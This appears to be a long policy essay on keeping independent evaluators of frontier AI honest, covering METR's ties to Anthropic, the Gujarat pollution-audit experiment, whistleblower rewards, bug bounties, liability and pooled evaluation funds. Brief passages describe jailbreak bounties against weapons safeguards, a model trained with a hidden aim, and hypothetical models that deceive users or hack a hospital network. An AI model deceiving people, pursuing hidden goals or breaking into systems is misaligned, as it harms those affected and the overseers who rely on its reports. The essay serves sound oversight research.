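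The estimate offers some reassurance about a different bias, which is that METR's staff might want alarming results because many of them worry about AI. Mowshowitz writes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR published a much higher figure than its staff had predicted, as one would expect if the evidence had changed their minds.

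### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Four days after Altman's pledge, Gyges answered the question in the essay's title with a flat no. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges finds the idea that METR is a meaningful check so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

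Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The best answer to this is METR's November publications, which came out after the essay. In them, METR told the public that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which evaluators under Anthropic's control would hardly have done. But METR might have criticized Anthropic more severely if its staff had known nobody there, and only an evaluator without those ties could show whether friendship made a difference.

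Evaluators with no personal ties to AI developers are hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well and most of them know one another. METR could reduce the problem at little expense by moving out of the shared offices and keeping people with close friends at Anthropic off assessments of the company. It could also have someone from outside the field review its drafts.

Gyges is right about staffing. Two and a half people can investigate one question in eleven weeks, but a team of that size, or even six people, can't watch everything Anthropic does. METR's new donations will help, though it has other projects to pay for and must compete for staff with companies that offer shares. Embedded evaluators could still catch a lot if they choose what to examine without warning, as tax inspectors do when they audit a small share of returns. GovAI lists unannounced assessments among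 the options for embedded evaluators.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Banks can't refuse their examiners, who have access by law, but Anthropic could end METR's access tomorrow and suffer only embarrassment. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore overstates what the arrangement provides. METR has already warned the public against treating some of its work as formal oversight. It can inform the people who do have authority, such as legislators, courts and Anthropic's own directors, but only while it has access or is free to describe what it saw.

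GovAI recommends terms that would make it harder for developers to use access against evaluators. Evaluators would get whatever access they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse, and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and never a finding just because it was unfavourable. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body. A fixed schedule would also help because readers would notice if a report didn't appear.

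Evaluators would still care about being invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the independence rules of AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluation. He argues that the rules can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. As he reads them, they also don't cover pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while it was offering to quadruple her salary. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it would deal with the job offers, but no comparable rule could deal with access unless someone other than the developer granted it.

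Bak-Coleman also distrusts the donors. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators, charitable foundations and AI companies that exchange staff and money. The head of Guidelight, for example, had worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose pooled funds also support METR. Much of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major threat. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their close ties to the movement.

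We should expect METR's reports to be too reassuring if it wants to keep Anthropic happy, but too alarming if it wants to please worried donors. Both pressures could be real without cancelling out, because donors who fear AI and a developer that wants to impress investors may both welcome a frightening estimate of how fast AI is improving.

### Evaluators who work for governments

A government evaluator needs neither fees nor donations, and no developer can reduce its budget directly. The main examples are Britain's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Both have relied on voluntary agreements to test models before release. The British government set up its institute in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand access to a model. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

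Unlike METR, a government can pass a law requiring access if companies stop cooperating. This gives developers a reason to keep cooperating even after an unflattering report. The threat is more credible from the US government than from the British one, because the leading developers are American and Britain can't easily compel them to hand over an unreleased model. AISI therefore has to offer them something useful, such as expert advice on flaws they can fix before release. It published its own measurements of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but a developer that disliked such reports could withhold its next model.

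Ministers also want things from AI companies. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute's staff earn nothing from that agreement, but the government would find it awkward if they declared Anthropic's models unsafe.

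The US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and openly changed its purpose. The institute's new tasks included serving as the industry's main point of contact in government and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An evaluator with those duties has a reason to judge American models leniently, even though no company pays it.

That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding suited the US government, which wanted the world to buy American AI. It may also have been correct, and other researchers could check it by repeating the tests, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They couldn't check a favourable report on an unreleased American model this way.

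## Paying evaluators for being right

When others can repeat a measurement, as they can with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, the evaluator's pay can depend on how well the first result holds up. Similarly, sellers on Knuteson's exchange make money if their answers prove right and lose it if they prove wrong. An experiment in India included pay for accuracy in a package of reforms for pollution auditors, and their reports became far more honest.

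### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to have an outside firm audit their pollution every year. The auditors take air and water samples on three visits and report to the state regulator. Until recently each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

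The regulator let the researchers change the rules for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, for 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
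- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The percentages below are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants combined.

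| | Readings over the legal limit, according to the re-checks | Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 44% | 16% | 29 points |
| New rules | 39% | 33% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The old system had done worst on airborne particles, where auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit and re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of the factories, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

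In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

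Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was small. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them, and most of the AI evaluations described so far have no such regulator.

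### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once. They had too few factories to test each one separately.

There is some evidence on the accuracy bonus, because it started a year after the rest of the new rules. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no such jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but nobody randomized its timing, and something else could have changed that month. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped, since auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a re-check at one of their clients, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

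Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked, because an auditor whose work nobody checked could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another, and a calculation with figures from AI evaluation shows why. In an earlier example, an adverse report cost an evaluator an average of $16 million in future business from the developer. If a second team re-checks one evaluation in five and exposes a false pass 90% of the time, an evaluator who gives a false pass has an 18% chance of being caught and losing her accuracy bonus. The bonus would therefore have to exceed 16/0.18, or about $89 million, to outweigh the developer's business. If someone else assigns the evaluator and the developer can't drop her, she no longer risks losing the $16 million, so a modest bonus is enough.

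Gujarat's auditors were mostly falsifying readings, and it isn't clear that an accuracy bonus would reduce sincere bias as much. The forensic psychologists who favoured the side that hired them thought they were already being accurate. Regular re-checks might still help them by showing them errors they hadn't noticed. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer one the re-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors. The results still persuaded Gujarat to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015.

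### Who exposes corporate fraud

Unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who was asked for a report and only had to make it honest, an employee who discovers that her company is hiding something has to decide whether to speak at all. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

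| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Shareholders had money at stake and the SEC had a legal duty, but employees did better than both because they already knew what was going on.

Of the employees who blew the whistle and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Whistleblowing therefore raised an auditor's chance of losing the client by about 35 percentage points, close to the 40 points assumed in the $16 million example. Dyck and colleagues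 found no significant sign that these auditors won new clients in return.

Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the American government can collect 15–30% of what it recovers. These rewards are more often available in health care, because government programmes pay for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

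Such sums could encourage false accusations. Dyck and colleagues counted lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, and found that these made up a smaller share of cases in health care than in other industries. The Act pays accusers only if the government recovers money, which probably discourages people with weak evidence. The size of the effect is uncertain because health care differs from other industries in ways besides the rewards, and the study includes only 27 employees.

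In 2002, Congress gave employees protection against retaliation for reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect, though their data ended in 2004, which gave the law little time to work. But the share of detected frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, so a duty to look for fraud can apparently increase detection without a reward.

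### What the law offers AI whistleblowers

American lawmakers have mostly offered whistleblowers at AI companies protection rather than money. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic dangers, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection.

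The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it is neither catastrophic nor illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest federal proposal. It had not become law when they wrote in August, though its sponsors had also offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, but National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* confirms that the bill offers no reward.

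The bill also leaves out many evaluators. It covers a developer's employees and contractors, but not people at outside organizations that test a model under an unpaid agreement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that such an evaluator could discover that a developer had published only its favourable results. They want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They also want it to mention equity, because courts might not treat the loss of unvested shares as lost pay.

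Employees of AI companies can already earn rewards for reporting some kinds of misconduct, but none has much to do with public safety. The SEC pays people who report violations of securities law 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and Sayidali and colleagues note that it has rewarded outsiders as well as employees. An evaluator who proved that a developer had lied to investors about its safety tests might qualify. If the developer had used the same lie to win a government contract, the False Claims Act might apply. According to Congress.wiki, the proposed *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* would pay for tips about illegal exports, using a fund that would receive 10–30% of the fines.

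Rewards would have to be large to matter to someone with equity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. Even if he had been certain of a reward, 15% of the government's recovery would have covered that amount only if the recovery exceeded $13 million. In October 2026 President Trump promised people who report fraud 1% of the amount, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026). At that rate, the fraud would have to be worth $200 million to cover what Kokotajlo risked.

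Paying a share of the recovery has a more basic problem in AI safety, because the best warnings lead to no recovery. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law and the developer fixes it in time, nobody pays a fine and she gets nothing. A fixed payment for each verified warning would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which warnings were real.

### Paying for each flaw

AI companies already make fixed payments for one kind of warning through bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard meant to stop its model from answering dangerous questions about chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight levels of the test and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. Four people passed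 all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to keep their findings confidential.

A bounty reverses the usual conflict of interest, because the tester earns nothing by declaring the system safe. Bounties are therefore good for finding flaws that a friendly evaluator would miss, but they also reward exaggeration. If a report takes $200 worth of time to write and an accepted one pays $25,000, it is worth submitting anything with more than a 0.8% chance of acceptance. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI.

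A company could charge testers a deposit that they lose if it rejects their report, as Knuteson's exchange does with sellers, but this wouldn't help much. A $500 deposit raises the break-even chance only to 2.7%. To deter reports that are more likely wrong than right, the deposit would have to be about $24,600, which most independent researchers couldn't risk. A clear definition of success works better. If success means that the model answers all ten questions, a tester can't earn more by describing the result dramatically.

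Many dangers have no such definition. If a developer paid $25,000 for each sign that a model might deceive its users, testers would have an incentive to interpret ambiguous behaviour as deception, and the developer judging their reports would have an incentive to reject them. An unclaimed bounty is also weak evidence of safety, since good testers may have found better-paid work.

Apollo, OpenAI and the AI evaluators' open letter all reject payment that depends on findings. A flat fee favours neither a pass nor a failure, but it gives an evaluator no reason to work harder.

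Gujarat's bonus didn't favour passes or failures either, but it did reward careful work. An auditor who reported accurately earned the same whether the factory was filthy or clean. The open letter's rule, read literally, might forbid this bonus because it depends on how the findings compare with a re-check. A better rule would allow payment for accuracy but ban any payment that is higher for one conclusion than for another.

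### Making the developer pay for its mistakes

A developer that had to pay for the harm its models cause would have a financial reason to want accurate evaluations. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm to outsiders. A thorough evaluation costs $2 million and finds the flaw 80% of the time, while a quick one costs $500,000 and finds it 20% of the time. Fixing the flaw costs $10 million.

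| | Average total cost with the thorough evaluation | Average total cost with the quick one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all the harm | $7.4 million | $20.6 million |
| Developer pays for none of it | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |

Under liability, choosing the thorough evaluation saves the developer $13.2 million. The developer also has a reason to dismiss a flattering evaluator, because a missed flaw will cost far more than the evaluator's fee. Kalkar and colleagues cite Shavell's argument that companies know more than anyone else about the risks they create but may spend too little on understanding them. Liability can correct this only if the company can afford the damages, and the largest AI disasters could bankrupt most developers.

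The kind of liability also affects whether developers commission evaluations. If a victim has to prove negligence, a developer's own evaluation can become evidence against it, so its lawyers may prefer not to commission one. If the developer must pay whether or not it was careless, it has less reason to avoid an evaluation.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. Third parties' losses affect a company's share price the least. The clause would presumably cover a model that broke into a hospital's network on its own. It is less clear that it would cover a criminal using the model to break in, because the model would then be doing what its user intended.

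Insurance could turn a rare loss into a regular bill. In the example, an insurer that covered all the harm would pay out $5 million on average after the thorough evaluation and $20 million after the quick one. If premiums reflected this, the developer would save $15 million in premiums by spending an extra $1.5 million on testing. The insurer would also want an accurate report, because if it believed a flattering one, it might charge $5 million for a $20 million risk. An insurer is therefore much closer than a developer to the buyer Knuteson imagined, who checks an answer before staking money on it.

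Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude it from some business policies, and standard wording for excluding generative AI became available in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 1.5% of the $20 billion claim that Trout considered, and an insurer has no financial reason to worry about harm above the limit of its policy.

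Specialist insurers sell cover for AI products, and some require testing first. They mostly insure businesses against ordinary failures, such as a customer service program that gives false information. These failures happen often enough for an insurer to learn which tests predict claims. Nobody has a record of claims for AI catastrophes, so the premium for insuring against one would depend on the same uncertain judgments as the evaluation.

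### Re-checking an AI evaluation

Gujarat's scheme worked because an engineering college could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant again. AI evaluations could use several substitutes for this repeat measurement, each suited to different dangers.

| Re-check | Dangers it can score | Dangers it can't score |
|---|---|---|
| A second team repeats the tests | Measurable skills such as hacking, and safeguards that users can bypass | Dangers that both teams' methods miss |
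| Someone plants flaws for evaluators to find | Hidden aims, sabotage and weak monitoring of kinds that people know how to imitate | Kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of |
| Incidents after release | Frequent, visible failures such as invented facts or ignored restrictions | Rare disasters, and anything about a model that stays unreleased |
| Forecasts scored after release | Specific events within months, such as a new jailbreak | Catastrophes, and slow or disputed harms |

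Repeating tests is closest to what the colleges did. Kalkar and colleagues propose funding repeat tests with money that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. An oversight body would also review randomly chosen evaluations, and evaluators would have to redo unsupported work at their own expense.

But honest teams will often get different results. If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on AISI's simulated network is 30%, a second team making ten attempts would have about a 30% chance of seeing either at most one success or at least five. An evaluator shouldn't lose her bonus over a single mismatch. Gujarat's formula averaged the differences over nine pollutants, and an AI version would also need to combine many tests.

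Planted flaws are useful because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work, a method borrowed from forensic science. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, though without hiding that it was a test. It trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed. Planted flaws can therefore show whether evaluators have enough access as well as whether they are competent.

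A fair score needs many planted flaws. If there were only three, an evaluator who catches half of all flaws would still find all three one time in eight. It also needs some clean cases, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by raising the alarm every time. The hardest part is keeping the tests secret, because evaluators see only a few frontier models a year and might easily recognize a fake one. It would be easier to hide a staged incident among the thousands of logs that an embedded evaluator reads.

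Incidents after release can be used to check evaluators' judgments without anyone setting up a test, but the check is fair only if evaluators hear about the incidents. If a developer hid them, a lenient evaluator would look accurate. The number of incidents also depends on how many people use the model and for what, so it is better to score an evaluator on the rate of failures than on the total.

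Evaluators can replace vague verdicts with forecasts, which a proper scoring rule can grade. Instead of calling a safeguard "robust", an evaluator would give the probability that someone will publish a universal jailbreak within 90 days. Suppose two evaluators each assess the same number of safeguards, ten, of which five fail. One gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing, and the other gives each 60%. The Brier score, a common rule, averages the squared errors, so lower is better. The first evaluator scores 0.41 and the second 0.26. The questions need careful wording, because otherwise a developer that fixes a safeguard after a warning would make the warning look wrong. An evaluator also shouldn't be able to profit by publishing the jailbreak herself.

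None of these methods can settle whether a model would have helped someone start a pandemic, but they can score some of the findings behind that judgment, such as how well the model troubleshoots laboratory work and how long its safeguards last against skilled attackers. An evaluator who earns a bonus when those findings prove accurate has a reason to get them right, but also a reason to spend less time on questions that nobody will score, including how the findings add up to a risk of catastrophe. The bonus should therefore be small enough that she doesn't lose much pay by working on those questions too.

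## Rules that separate payment from the choice of evaluator

An accuracy bonus does little good if the developer can drop the evaluator who earns it. A pooled fund would prevent that, much as Gujarat's new rules did for pollution auditors. Several developers would pay into the fund, and a third party would assign the evaluators and pay them from it.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have published a detailed design for such a fund. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so their field would gain from it.

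The process starts with a law that requires developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. A fund administrator collects the fee, which depends on how much work the developer's models are likely to need. A public body approves the budget and the fees. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid compulsory fees for the government's review of their products.

A separate oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and for what kind of work. An organization qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms couldn't automatically assess an AI's hacking skills. The oversight body does no evaluations itself, since it would then be judging its own competitors.

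Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they will test and what evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rules out bidders that lack the necessary expertise, security or staff before it compares prices. If several remain, it can rotate the work among them or choose the best bid. The developer may object that an evaluator is unqualified or has a documented conflict of interest, but it can't name a replacement.

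The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it submits its final assessment. Before each payment, the administrator checks that certified people did the work and followed their plan, or justified any changes. It doesn't need to know what they found, and Kalkar and colleagues think that knowing might compromise its impartiality. An evaluator earns no more for passing a model or for finding extra faults.

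The oversight body then reviews a sample of the finished work. It can stop giving assignments to an evaluator with serious or repeated failings, or disqualify it. An evaluator's next job therefore depends on the quality of its work, not on whether the developer liked the result. In the earlier example, an adverse report would no longer cost the evaluator $16 million, unless the evaluator also sold the developer something else.

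Developers could still withhold information, in which case an arbitrator would make a binding decision on what they had to hand over. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding it.

The design is weaker on publication, because the public would get only a short statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. The full report would go to the developer, the oversight body and, if the developer had to correct something, a regulator or court.

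The benefit of assigning evaluators impartially also depends on which evaluators are on the list. Suppose, as before, that strict evaluators flag 80% of dangerous models and lenient ones flag 40%. If the developer picks a lenient evaluator, a dangerous model has a 40% chance of being flagged. Drawing at random from a list with equal numbers of each raises that chance to 60%. But if nine in ten evaluators on the list are lenient, a random draw raises it only to 44%.

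Brundage and colleagues are less committed to a pooled fund. They also consider payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but recommend none of these options yet because there is so little evidence of how well they work. They wanted progress towards some alternative to direct payment by the end of 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, Anthropic still pays Accenture directly.

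### Two existing models

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how compulsory funding can work. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and brokers must fund it or face legal action, so neither an audit firm nor its clients can punish the PCAOB by cutting off its money.

But the fee funds only the PCAOB. Each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and the PCAOB tries to catch bad audits afterwards. The PCAOB also depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it, and on Congress, which could abolish it.

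The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. The institute's research and review committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. The sponsors probably hope for different findings, since a regulator may welcome evidence of harm that a carmaker would prefer not to see. Each therefore has a reason to watch for bias in the other's favour. The institute still depends on funding from both.

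An AI version might combine money from developers and the US Department of Commerce. This would offer less protection, because the department's own AI evaluators are also responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. Both sponsors might want evaluations to find American models safe.

Developers could set up a fund voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that they pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first instalment from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This could start sooner than a compulsory fund because it needs no law, but a developer that objected to a report could stop contributing. If four developers contributed equally, the next budget would shrink by a quarter.

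Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, is partly protected from financial pressure by Meta. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the board's first six years. It can't take that money back, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust.

### Shares, clients and past jobs

A fund could still assign an evaluator who owns shares in the developer or used to work there. Several proposals therefore set rules for the evaluators themselves.

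The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, has issued a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard, like the forum's open letter, prohibits payment that depends on results. It also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The forum also recommends baseline contract terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for an evaluator who will accept less access or less freedom to publish. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and developers don't have to agree to them.

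Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, propose stricter rules on equity. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer and would have to disclose indirect holdings, such as those in an index fund. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Many experts on frontier AI own such shares, so a total ban might leave too few auditors.

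The lead auditor would sign the findings, a practice that has improved audits in finance. But a lead auditor who owns no shares might rely on a specialist who owns $2 million worth, and disclosing the holding wouldn't reduce what the specialist could lose. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude the specialist from the evaluation, along with anyone whose immediate family owned shares. That seems the better rule for people whose judgment could decide the verdict.

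Auditors also need a limit on how much they earn from any one client. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators with so few possible clients could meet it. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each of four frontier developers would have to earn at least 40% of its income elsewhere to keep each developer's share at or below 15%.

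Accenture would easily meet such a limit, because Anthropic's fees would be a tiny part of its revenue. A revenue limit could therefore favour large consultancies that have other business with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, but even that ban might not cover Accenture's work installing Claude for other companies.

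Past and future jobs are harder to regulate. GovAI suggests making evaluators wait before they can join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. It also suggests rotating evaluators between reviews so that they don't grow too close to the developer's staff, although each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems. Nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and auditors already work under similar rules.

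However, GovAI thinks that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. It prefers to have evaluators disclose their ties and to manage each tie according to how serious it is. Disclosure works well for shares, which people can count, but less well for loyalty, because people who don't notice their own bias, like the forensic psychologists, can't disclose it.

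| Rule | Failure it addresses | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Choice and payment | Personal holdings; limited publication |
| Inspection of auditors, as by the PCAOB | Poor work, after the event | Choice and payment |
| No payment that depends on results | Payment for a particular finding | Choice, including the hope of another contract |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Payment, where one client dominates | Choice and access |
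| No direct shares for lead auditors | The lead auditor's personal holdings | Colleagues' holdings; friendships |
| Waiting period before joining a developer | Hope of a job there | Choice and access |
| Binding arbitration over information | Access | Publication |
| Compulsory publication of reports | Publication, except for redacted parts | Choice and payment |

### What is binding and what is only a promise

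Three American states have frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York), but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would use an independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Every large frontier developer, once a year |
| California SB 813 | Law; the state must act by 2028 | Developers that want one |
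| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories, if they can find a qualified one |
| Federal bills | Proposals | Developers covered by the bill, if it passes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | Developers that opt in |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie any payment to the audit's results. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

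These rules still let the developer choose and pay its auditor and hire a different one the next year, so an auditor that writes an adverse report could still lose its next contract. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". The phrase presumably covers shares, but a court might have to decide whether it covers a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic. The Act requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest among individual members of the audit team, but doesn't say that a member with shares must step aside.

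Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can. The Act entitles the state's attorney general only to the redacted report.

The Illinois General Assembly also banned developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could apply to a developer that lied about a test, but probably not to employees who had sincerely convinced themselves of a convenient conclusion.

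California is starting by building up a supply of evaluators. A state law requires an agency to select and regulate independent verification organizations and to develop standards with outside groups, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A companion law creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports.

An early draft of SB 813 would have required conflict-of-interest rules. It would also have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organization had certified its model. Neither provision appears in the summary of the final law. Dropping the presumption was probably good for honesty, because developers would have a strong reason to want a certificate that protects them from lawsuits, even if the evaluation behind it were poor. In a similar pilot programme in Connecticut, companies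 that pass an evaluation can get support for their defence in civil cases.

In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as GovAI quotes it. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who sign comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed. They added that the promise depends on finding a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators could excuse a developer from it.

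Congress has passed nothing comparable. Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require audits twice a year by federally licensed organizations. It would also protect those organizations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Evaluators could publish unfavorable findings without fear of being sued by the developer, but the rule would also largely protect careless or sincerely biased evaluators from lawsuits by victims. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require assessments by licensed organizations every six months.

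By December, the newsletter Transformer had listed three major proposals, none of them law. It reported that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers, so developers would presumably not choose their evaluators.

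Leading developers and the Trump administration back the White House accord. Kalkar and colleagues think it could devalue independent evaluation, because it endorses letting developers decide whether to have an evaluation, who does it and what to pay.

### Shortages, delays and capture

Strict rules could leave too few people to do the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist organizations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Even so, if there were 300 and the rules excluded half, the remaining 150 could staff 25 teams the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic. The shortage would be worse in specialties such as biological weapons. There, Brundage and colleagues suggest, people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties.

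A pooled fund might also be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If bidding took three weeks, selection two and an appeal another two, only a week or two would remain for testing, and a report that arrives after the release can't influence the decision to release. The fund could avoid most of this delay by assigning each developer an evaluator for a year, completing the security checks at the start, and having the evaluator test each new model as it appeared. Rotating evaluators every year would limit how close they grew to the developer.

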